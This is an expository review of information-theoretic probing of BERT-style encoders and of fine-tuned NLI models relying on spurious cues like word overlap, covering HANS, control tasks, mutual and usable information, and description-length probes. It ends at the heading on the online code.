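# Information-theoretic probing and reliance on spurious features in BERT-style models

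## Spurious features, fine-tuned BERT models and probes

A language model such as BERT turns text into lists of numbers, and researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on those numbers to find out what information they contain. Probing has revealed a good deal of information about grammar and some about meaning in BERT. Other research studies the same models after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, and finds that their answers often follow a *spurious feature*, a shallow cue that happened to go with the right label in the training data. Researchers connect the two with information-theoretic probing. They measure, in bits, how easily a classifier can recover a feature from a model, and use that number to predict or detect which features the model's answers depend on.

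### How BERT arrives at a label

Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced the model in *BERT* (2018). BERT is an encoder, meaning it takes in text and returns vectors (lists of numbers) instead of more text. It cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called self-attention updates every token's vector using the vectors of all the tokens to its left and right. The final vector for a word such as "lawyer" therefore depends on the rest of the sentence. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million weights; the larger has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million weights.

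Training happens in two stages. The first, *pre-training*, needs no human labels, only a lot of text. Devlin and colleagues used 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained BERT to predict the original tokens. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a placeholder and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They also gave BERT pairs of sentences, half of them consecutive in the source and half paired at random, and trained it to distinguish the two kinds.

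BERT puts a special classification token, CLS, in front of every input. The token doesn't correspond to any word. Tasks that need one answer per input use its final vector, called the CLS representation. Pre-training uses this vector only to predict whether two sentences were consecutive, and Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful representation of the sentence before fine-tuning.

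*Fine-tuning* trains the model further on labelled examples of one task, after adding a single output layer. If C is the CLS vector, with H numbers, and the task has K labels, the new layer is a K × H table of weights W. The model's probabilities for the labels are softmax(CWᵀ), where softmax turns any list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training raises the probability of the correct label by adjusting all of BERT's weights along with the new ones. For a three-label task on the smaller BERT, the new layer has only 2,304 weights, compared with BERT's 110 million. Nearly everything the fine-tuned model can do with a sentence therefore comes from what the encoder learned in pre-training or from how fine-tuning changed it.

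### Target features and spurious features

The best-known case of a fine-tuned BERT relying on a spurious feature comes from natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "the lawyer followed the judge" does not entail the hypothesis "the judge followed the lawyer". But every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so a model that predicts entailment whenever this is true will get the pair wrong.

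Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) define spurious features in general terms in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. Each input x has a label y, which is 0 or 1. A feature is a function that is 1 when the input has some property and 0 otherwise. A *target feature* t fixes the label by definition, meaning that some function f gives f(t(x)) = y for every possible labelled input, including those outside the training set. All other features count as spurious. This definition is very wide and includes properties unrelated to the label, but the spurious features s that matter are those that often occur together with t in the training data.

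With one t and one s, there are four kinds of example. In the table, t is "the premise entails the hypothesis" and s is "all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise". The pairs about dogs come from the annotator guidelines for SNLI, an older NLI dataset. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces these guidelines.

| Kind | t | s | Premise | Hypothesis |
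|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 | The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. |
| s-only | 0 | 1 | The lawyer followed the judge. | The judge followed the lawyer. |
| t-only | 1 | 0 | Two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors. |
| neither | 0 | 0 | Two dogs are running through a field. | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

If a training set holds only "both" and "neither" examples, the rules "answer by t" and "answer by s" give the same output on every example, so the data doesn't favour either rule. S-only examples distinguish the two, because the rule based on s gets them wrong. Lovering and colleagues call the share of s-only examples in the training set the s-only rate, and treat it as the evidence against the spurious feature. At test time they measure the s-only error, the share of s-only examples that the model gets wrong. A high s-only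 error is a sign of *reliance* on s, in the sense that changing s alone would change the model's output.

### The overlap heuristic

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) asked whether NLI models use the word-overlap rule. They first counted how often the rule works in their training set, MNLI, which has 392,702 premise–hypothesis pairs from several genres. All the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise in 2,158 pairs labelled entailment and 261 pairs with another label. The rule is therefore right in 89% of the cases where it applies, which Lovering and colleagues round to 90%.

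The 261 counterexamples also make up just 0.07% of the training set, and they are weaker evidence against the overlap rule than they appear. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can get those right by adding a second shallow rule about negation and keeping the overlap rule for the rest.

MNLI is messier than the four-way scheme, partly because t often occurs without s, which Lovering and colleagues assume never happens in training. About a third of MNLI pairs are entailments, and only 2,158 of those have full overlap, so nearly all the entailed pairs are t-only. No model could score well on MNLI by using overlap alone. At most, overlap is one of the cues a fine-tuned model uses, and it overrides the others when the words match.

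To see whether it does take over, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a *challenge set* of test examples on which a spurious feature often points to the wrong label. HANS covers the overlap rule and two special cases of it. The subsequence heuristic assumes that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words, and the constituent heuristic assumes that it entails any complete phrase of its parse tree. For each of the three rules, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or object of every verb, so that a model could not label a hypothesis correctly just because it was implausible. Since contradiction and "leaves it open" are hard to tell apart in these sentences, both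 count as non-entailment, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test set. Its accuracy on HANS was as follows.

| Heuristic | A pair on which it fails | Where entailment is correct | Where it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
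| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT's accuracy was 0% on the group of sentence pairs in which the subject and object swap places, such as the pair about the lawyer and the judge.

Difficulty alone does not explain BERT's errors on HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, after McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 of 200 who failed simple control questions, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers made errors about equally often on both labels, whereas nearly all of BERT's errors were on one label. The architecture is not the obstacle either, since BERT's accuracy rounded to 100% on every part of HANS when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI. BERT also reached 100% on pairs with swapped subjects and objects when the added data contained none of that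 type. But when the added data left out misleading conjunction pairs, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with "The presidents saw the tourists", BERT got 8% of them right.

Other cues appear in the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses. Without such cues, it would have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which gives 34% accuracy on SNLI and 35% on MNLI, but it reached 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses to fit given labels, and they tended to use words like "nobody", "never" and "nothing" in contradictions. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found similar cues in six of the ten datasets they examined, including SNLI, where their hypothesis-only model reached 69%.

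### Whether the cues persist

These results date from 2018 and 2019. In the HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues claim only that BERT's behaviour is consistent with the heuristics. They did not test whether BERT's output changes when the overlap is removed from a sentence pair but the meaning is kept, a gap that later work has tried to fill.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had one language model propose surface patterns in MNLI and kept ten that a statistical test associated with a label. A second model then rewrote examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. If the fine-tuned classifier's probability for the associated label dropped, they counted the pattern as one the classifier uses. BERT used nine of the ten, including negation in the hypothesis and three forms of word overlap. RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, used six. Neither model used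 one pattern that was very strongly associated with its label in the data (an odds ratio of 10), so a correlation in the training set does not guarantee that a model will use it. Removing one pattern often removes others too, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat their effect sizes as upper bounds.

Their BERT scored 52% on HANS as a whole, and their RoBERTa scored 74%. Better pre-training evidently helps, but both encoders are old, and the result does not extend to newer ones.

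Recent evidence for generative language models is thinner. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI did better on HANS with the paper's training method than without it. The gains were mostly on the non-entailment pairs, where one would expect room for improvement if ordinary fine-tuning had left some of the overlap rule in place. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model tested without NLI fine-tuning, scored 52.3% on HANS. A score near 50% is hard to interpret because a model could get it by guessing or by always outputting "entailment". In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on inference pairs with metaphors tended to be lower where the two sentences shared less wording, but this is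 a correlation across datasets that may also differ in other ways. So the cues have not simply disappeared, but only the BERT and RoBERTa results come from a direct test of reliance on them.

### What an ordinary probe measures

Researchers use challenge sets to test a model's outputs and probes to examine its internal representations. To probe BERT for a feature, they run sentences labeled for that feature through the model and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the resulting vectors. The score is the classifier's accuracy, or a similar measure, on held-out sentences. Early probes tested for features such as part of speech and sentence length, according to *CxGBERT* (2020).

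BERT's weights usually stay frozen during this procedure. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) explains that training could otherwise change the encoder's representations to suit the probe, and the score would then describe the changed encoder instead of the original.

The feature that matters for the lawyer and the judge is the *semantic role*, roughly who does what to whom. In "the lawyer followed the judge", the lawyer is the agent and the judge is the patient; in the other sentence, the roles are reversed. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, a method suited to such relations. The probe receives only the vectors of the words in question, here the verb and one noun phrase, so any information it uses about how the two are connected must already have been put into those vectors by the encoder. Lovering and colleagues,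 citing this line of work, note that probes recover semantic roles from BERT with over 90% accuracy.

That figure needs a baseline. Tenney and colleagues found that BERT-style encoders gave large gains over context-free word vectors on syntactic features, but only fairly small gains on semantic ones. Much of a high score on roles can come from the words themselves, since in most sentences about a lawyer and a document, the lawyer is the reader. The words don't help when a sentence describes one person following another, because either could be the follower. HANS relies on such pairs, and a probe's average score on ordinary text doesn't show how well it does on them.

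Even so, the two bodies of results sit awkwardly together. If BERT's vectors mark the lawyer as agent in one sentence and as patient in the other, they hold what a model needs to reject the entailment. The fine-tuned model gets every such pair wrong. Lovering and colleagues ask why a model would prefer the weaker feature when both are extractable and the training data supports both. (Strictly, semantic roles are an ingredient of the target feature and not the target feature itself, and fine-tuning still has to learn to compare them across the two sentences.)

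McCoy and colleagues blame the training set. They think BERT most likely had the information about subjects and objects, but MNLI did not make clear how it bears on inference. This seems right, and the retraining experiment supports it, but it only explains why fine-tuning could settle on overlap, not why it did so when a small number of examples (261) counted against it. Lovering and colleagues propose that the outcome depends on how easily a feature can be extracted from the pre-trained model, as well as on the evidence for it. When two features both fit the data, fine-tuning tends to use the one that is easier to extract. Accuracy is too coarse to compare features when a probe can read both well, so they measure ease by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the representations.

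Researchers use probes in this way before fine-tuning, to predict whether a model will rely on a feature, and after fine-tuning, to detect whether it does. In both cases, they infer that the model relies on a feature from the fact that a probe can read it. This inference takes four steps, any of which could fail.

(a) The probe's success reflects the representation rather than the probe's own learning. A classifier with enough capacity and labelled sentences might learn semantic roles itself from vectors that hold little more than the words and their positions.

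(b) The fine-tuned model uses the feature that was easier to extract before fine-tuning. In the running example, overlap would have to be so much easier to extract than who followed whom that 261 counterexamples could not offset the difference.

A model doesn't necessarily use a feature that a probe can read from its vectors after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the encoder only as far as this reduces the training loss, so information left over from pre-training may remain in the vectors without affecting the output.

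(d) The probe has detected the named feature rather than something correlated with it. In English the agent usually comes before the verb, so a probe for agents can score well by using word order. Only sentences like "the judge was followed by the lawyer", where the agent follows the verb, would reveal this.

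## Information that is present and information a probe can use

A probe's accuracy depends on the vectors it receives and on what it learns from its labelled examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) showed how much the probe's own learning can contribute. The paper studied ELMo, an encoder slightly older than BERT, which passes a context-free vector for each word through two layers that take in the surrounding sentence. A linear probe, which has a single table of weights, read parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the upper layer with 96.6% accuracy. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's two layers with an untrained network, the same kind of probe reached 96.3%. A larger probe did slightly better on the untrained network than on ELMo's upper layer, with 97.1% accuracy against 97.0%.

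Part-of-speech probes probably score almost as well on ELMo with random layers as on trained ELMo because most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that can tell which word a vector stands for can memorise that word's usual tag, and random layers do not erase the word's identity. The similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's training on whole sentences added almost nothing about parts of speech.

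### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang built *control tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real task and in the same proportions. They then relabelled the corpus so that each word had the same random tag in every sentence, and trained a probe of the same design on the new labels. Since the tags are arbitrary, the encoder cannot have learned them in pre-training. The probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag, and it can only guess on words missing from its training data.

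*Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's lower layer, in percent.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

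The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large ones can learn an arbitrary labelling of the vocabulary almost as well as they learn grammar. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to regularize a probe, but here it lowered the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from 4.5 to 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy.

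Hewitt and Liang also tested a task that depends more on the sentence, predicting which other word each word attaches to in the grammatical tree. For the control, they randomly assigned every word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The probe with one large hidden layer got 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, got 89.0% on real grammar and had a selectivity of 6.6. Accuracy doesn't show whether the larger probe did better on real grammar because it found structure that the bilinear probe couldn't extract or just because it is better at learning the task.

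Selectivity separates ELMo from the untrained network. For the linear probe, selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network, 26.0 on ELMo's lower layer and 31.4 on its upper layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the upper layer, so a probe that still tags accurately there must be using something other than word identity.

Selectivity may depend on the vectors as well as on the probe, because a control task gets easier when the vectors make word identity easy to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a method that probes a language model through prompts. The method scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the representation can still help a probe when the labels are random.

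Researchers still use selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a check on probe accuracy, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds the same word-by-word control for part-of-speech probes. But a control only guards against the cue it was designed to catch. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so the easy cue is position rather than word identity. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is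 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

### Mutual information

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) treat probing as a way to estimate how much information the vectors contain about a feature, a quantity that information theory defines exactly. They reject the question of whether the representation or the probe deserves credit for the probe's accuracy.

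Let F be the value of the feature, X the sentence and R its representation. The *entropy* of F is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(F) = −Σ p(f) log₂ p(f)

A feature that is present in half of all sentences has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is present in a tenth of them has 0.47 bits. The *conditional entropy* H(F | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once R is known. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

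I(F; R) = H(F) − H(F | R)

Nobody can compute H(F | R) directly, because that would take the true probability p of each feature value given each vector. A probe supplies an estimate q of that probability, and its average loss on new examples (the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ q for the correct value) comes to

loss = H(F | R) + KL(p‖q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the loss is never below H(F | R), and I(F; R) is at least H(F) minus the loss. If a feature has 1 bit of entropy and a probe's loss is 0.3 bits, the vectors contain at least 0.7 bits of information about the feature. If a larger probe reduces the loss to 0.1 bits, the lower bound rises to 0.9 bits.

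Contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple, Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex, because a weaker probe only gives a worse estimate of the information in the representation. They call the choice between saying that the representation encodes a property and saying that the probe learned it a false dichotomy.

The argument has an awkward consequence. The *data-processing inequality* is a theorem that no computation on X can increase the information it contains about F. BERT is such a computation, and it involves no randomness once trained. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. This is a mild assumption if one ignores rounding, since there are far more possible vectors than sentences. It means that some function, however complicated, recovers the sentence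 from the vectors. Applying the inequality once to BERT and once to that inverse function gives

I(F; X) ≥ I(F; BERT(X)) ≥ I(F; BERT⁻¹(BERT(X))) = I(F; X)

Because BERT gives different sentences different vectors, its vectors contain exactly as much information about any feature as the sentences do. The same is true of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which a table that assigns each sentence its own whole number has the same mutual information with any feature as BERT's representation does.

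A target feature t and a spurious feature s are both functions of the input, so a representation R that preserves all the information in the input leaves no uncertainty about either. Therefore I(t; R) = H(t) and I(s; R) = H(s), and these entropies depend only on how often each feature occurs in the data. If entailment and full word overlap each held for half the pairs in a dataset, both values would be 1 bit, for BERT and for a random network alike. So mutual information cannot show that overlap is more available to a model than who followed whom.

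### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues do not give up on measurement. They replace the control task with a *control function* c, which deliberately throws away part of the representation, and they ask how much information goes with it. The *gain* is

G = I(F; R) − I(F; c(R)) = H(F | c(R)) − H(F | R)

Their control functions keep only the identity of the word. One replaces BERT's vector with the word's fastText vector, a context-free embedding trained on a large text corpus. Another uses a vector that starts out random for each word. The gain is the information that the context in BERT's vector adds beyond the word's identity. They estimated this gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate to find a good one.

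In English, the part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe's remaining uncertainty was 0.64 bits with only the initially random vectors, 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. BERT's gain over fastText is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. The estimated gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages, and was largest in Korean, at 0.27 bits. BERT did better on dependency labels such as subject and object, which depend more on the rest of the sentence. Its gain over fastText was positive in every language, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 bits (12%) in English.

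For parts of speech, the estimated information gain of BERT over fastText was −0.13 bits in Turkish and −0.11 in Tamil. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector determines the word and the word determines the fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to probes that had too little data to learn the mapping from BERT's vector to the word. They conclude that the field needs a definition of how easily information can be extracted. The negative estimates support this conclusion better than the positive ones do, because they show that the measured quantity depends on something besides the amount of information. A perfect probe would not solve the problem, because the gain would then equal the information that the sentence adds to the word, which is a property of the language and not of BERT.

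They also object that control tasks remove the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. The ideal solver for such a task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. Since learning words is partly memorisation, they see no reason to prefer probes that memorise poorly.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues dismissed. They write the probe's loss as

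loss = H(F) − I(F; R) + KL(p‖q)

A probe's loss can be low because the representation contains much information about the feature or because the probe fits the true probabilities closely. These correspond to the two explanations Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions are effectively equivalent. If one measures both in cross-entropy, each has an error equal to the difference between two KL terms, and with perfectly random controls the two errors differ only by terms that don't affect the choice of probe.

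The proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, but each of Hewitt and Liang's labels depends on the word, which the vectors reveal. This is how a probe could score above 90% on them. The experiments do not resolve this problem. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy measurements of a single kind of control are just as low. That comparison mostly shows how differently accuracy and cross-entropy rank probes.

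Their formula is still useful, especially alongside the data-processing result. H(F) is the same for every representation of the same data, and so is I(F; R) as long as the representations keep sentences distinct. Any difference in a probe's loss between BERT and an untrained network must then come entirely from the KL term. This term is estimation error in Pimentel and colleagues' framework. It is also the quantity to compare when asking whether a feature is easier to read from one representation than from another.

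### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits of the predictor into the definition of information. One first fixes a family V of allowed predictors, for instance all linear probes. The uncertainty about F given R is then the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(F | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[R](F)]

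Here f[R](F) is the probability that the predictor f, given R, assigns to the correct value. H_V(F) is the lowest average loss that the family can reach without seeing R. The *usable information*, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(R → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F | R)

The family V must include predictors that ignore their input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family it can be less, and the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the message's topic as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. Ordinary text classifiers can extract almost no information about the topic from the encrypted version and a good deal from the plain one, so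 decrypting the message increases the usable information.

The smallest example uses two random bits, b₁ and b₂. Let the feature F be their parity, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. One representation contains both bits, and the other contains only their parity. F has an entropy of 1 bit, and each representation determines it completely, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with F.

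A linear probe on the two bits computes a score z = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + c and turns it into a probability that F is 1. To predict F well, it must give high scores to (0,1) and (1,0) and low scores to (0,0) and (1,1). But the scores in each of these two groups add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so both groups have the same average score whatever the weights. Because the loss is a convex function of the score, it is lowest for a given average when all four scores are equal. The best common score is 0, which gives every pair a probability of one half. The lowest loss is therefore 1 bit, the same as without any input, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

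On the representation that gives the parity, the probe's loss approaches 0 as its positive weight grows, so the usable information is 1 bit.

| Representation | Mutual information | Usable by a linear probe | Usable with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Their parity | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A hidden layer helps because one unit can detect that at least one bit is 1 and another that both are, and the parity follows by subtraction. (A linear rule can also get three of the four pairs right, by answering 1 unless both bits are 0. But any confidence in that rule costs more bits on the fourth pair than it saves on the other three, so 75% accuracy and zero usable information are compatible.)

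An encoder can make information usable by a probe, just as computing the parity of a string of bits does. The words of a sentence and their order determine whether the judge followed the lawyer or the lawyer followed the judge, but a simple classifier would struggle to work this out from an ordered list of the words. If BERT's layers combine the words so that a linear probe can read who followed whom, BERT has created usable information without creating any mutual information.

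Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from a finite sample. The bound grows with the complexity of the family and, for typical families, shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it. A version for single examples measures how many bits seeing the input saves on that example. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this value can be negative when a model would do better to ignore its input. A model that confidently answers "entailment" for the lawyer and the judge would have a negative value on that pair.

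### Conditional probing

Usable information lets researchers compare BERT with a baseline, such as context-free word vectors. The common method is to train one probe on each and subtract the baseline's score from BERT's. Hewitt and colleagues show that this subtraction can hide what a representation contributes. They imagine a representation that records a word's part of speech only when it is not the usual one for that word. Since unusual uses are rare, a probe on this representation does worse than a probe on word vectors, and the subtraction gives a negative number even though the representation contains the information that the word vectors lack.

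Their alternative, *conditional probing*, also takes two probes. One receives the baseline B joined to the representation R, and the other receives B joined to a string of zeros. The difference between their scores estimates

I_V(R → F | B) = H_V(F | B) − H_V(F | B, R)

which is what R adds for someone who already has B. Suppose a feature has four equally likely values, coded by two random bits, and the baseline gives one bit while the representation gives the other. Separate probes each get 1 bit, and subtraction gives 0. A linear probe with both inputs gets 2 bits, so the conditional score is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

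In practice, Pimentel and colleagues measure gain by subtracting the control's score from the score of the representation R. This causes no problem for mutual information, because the control function computes its output from R, so R contains all the information in that output. But a limited probe may be unable to carry out that computation, and the subtraction then lowers R's score for information that is present but hard to extract.

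Hewitt and colleagues tried both methods with linear probes, using each model's context-free input layer as the baseline. On ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline disappeared once the probe also had the input layer. On RoBERTa, later layers appeared to lose part-of-speech information under subtraction, but conditional probing showed that they keep the part that the input layer lacks. For names of people and places and for sentiment, the pattern across RoBERTa's layers was the same under both methods.

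The same idea applies to spurious features in a dataset. Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, trained a small classifier on shallow cues alone and fine-tuned a BERT-style model on the full text, then subtracted the second model's loss from the first's. They did not need to give the second model the cues separately, because the full text already contains them. On MNLI, the full text provided 0.98 bits per example (reported as 0.68 nats) beyond what punctuation and common function words provide. When they added word overlap to the cues, the figure fell only to 0.92 bits.

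Word overlap accounts for about 0.06 bits per example on MNLI, out of the 1.58 bits needed to choose among three labels. This is an average over the whole dataset, so it does not show how closely a model follows overlap on the pairs where all the words match.

### Dependence on the probe family

One objection is that usable information depends on the probe as well as the representation. In the parity example, the two bits contain either 0 bits or 1 bit of usable information, depending on whether the probe has a hidden layer, so a researcher who dislikes one answer can pick a different probe. Hewitt and colleagues accept this dependence and treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about the form in which a model stores a feature. They do not say which family is correct, and the reasons for the hypothesis have to come from outside the theory.

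In studies of reliance, a good reason to use linear probes on the CLS vector of a fine-tuned model is that BERT's output layer is also linear. If the CLS vector encoded a feature only in the way that two bits encode their parity, the output layer could not use it, and a measurement that counted the feature as fully available would be misleading.

The reply is weaker for vectors taken before fine-tuning, which are the ones that matter for prediction. Fine-tuning adjusts all of BERT's layers, and a lower layer could learn to compute the parity and pass it to higher layers. A linear probe on the frozen vectors can therefore understate what information the model can use after fine-tuning. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes a rule for choosing a probe's architecture so that the probe measures how much information a model could extract from its representations. This measurement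 is only an upper bound on what the model does extract, and the paper leaves open how loose the bound is.

Usable information also leaves out how hard a feature is to learn, because it is defined by the best probe in the family, however many examples it takes to find that probe. If linear probes can read both the target feature and the spurious one perfectly, the usable information about each is just its entropy, so comparing the two reveals no more than mutual information did. Yet one feature might need a hundred labelled examples and the other a hundred thousand. That difference matters when a model has only 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule to learn from.

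*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) responds to the data-processing result by defining information for an agent that has to learn the probabilities from finite data. Under this definition, more data can add information, processing can help, and some information can hurt. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) evaluates probes by description length, which also accounts for the effort of learning.

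## Description length as a measure of how easily a feature is extracted

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov treat a probe as a way of sending data. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have BERT's vectors for the same sentences, but only the sender has the labels, which record whether each sentence has some feature. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If the feature is easy to read from the vectors, the message can be short because the receiver can work out most of the labels from them. The length of the message is the *description length* of the labels given the vectors (abbreviated MDL, for minimum description length). A lower MDL means the feature is easier to extract.

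### Why a loss is a number of bits

The Kraft inequality connects probabilities to message lengths. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) explains that every probability distribution has a matching lossless code that uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p. For example, four outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 can be assigned the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits equal −log₂ of the probabilities, and the receiver can always tell where one codeword ends and the next begins.

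A trained probe supplies such a distribution for every label. If the sender and the receiver both have the probe, the labels cost

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the vector for example i and yᵢ is its label. (Rounding adds at most one bit to the whole message.) This is the probe's cross-entropy loss summed over the dataset. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01 bits. One to which it gave 0.01 costs 6.6 bits, so confident errors are expensive. With no probe at all, n labels with K possible values cost n log₂ K bits. *Compression* is this no-learning cost divided by the description length.

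The formula leaves out the bits needed to transmit the probe, which the receiver cannot train without the labels. A large enough probe could memorise every label and reduce the loss to almost zero, but the sender would then have to transmit the probe, which contains the labels in another form. The same applies in a control task, where the sender would have to transmit the table of words and random tags that the probe memorises. Voita and Titov therefore count the bits for both the labels and the probe, and they do this in two ways.

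### The variational code

Sending a probe's weights uncompressed would take far more bits than the probe could save. One of Voita and Titov's probes has 1,024 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 45 outputs, or about 2 million weights. At 32 bits each, the weights would take 66 million bits, while the 950,028 training labels take only 5.2 million bits to send without a probe.

Most of those bits would specify weights far more precisely than the task requires. The *variational code* charges for each weight only to the precision that the labels call for. The sender and the receiver agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that must have a particular value and wide for those that hardly matter. The description length is

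L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_{θ∼β} [Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first part is the number of bits needed to encode the weights, measured by how far β has moved from the prior. The second part is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, averaged over weights θ drawn from β. For example, suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1/8 after training, encoding it takes about 3 bits. If the weight doesn't affect the labels, its distribution stays equal to the prior and encoding it takes no bits.

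Training minimises the whole sum, so it moves a weight away from the prior only when this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for describing the weights. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours weights of zero, so training also removes units that the probe doesn't need. The number of units left is a second sign of how complicated the rule was.

### The online code

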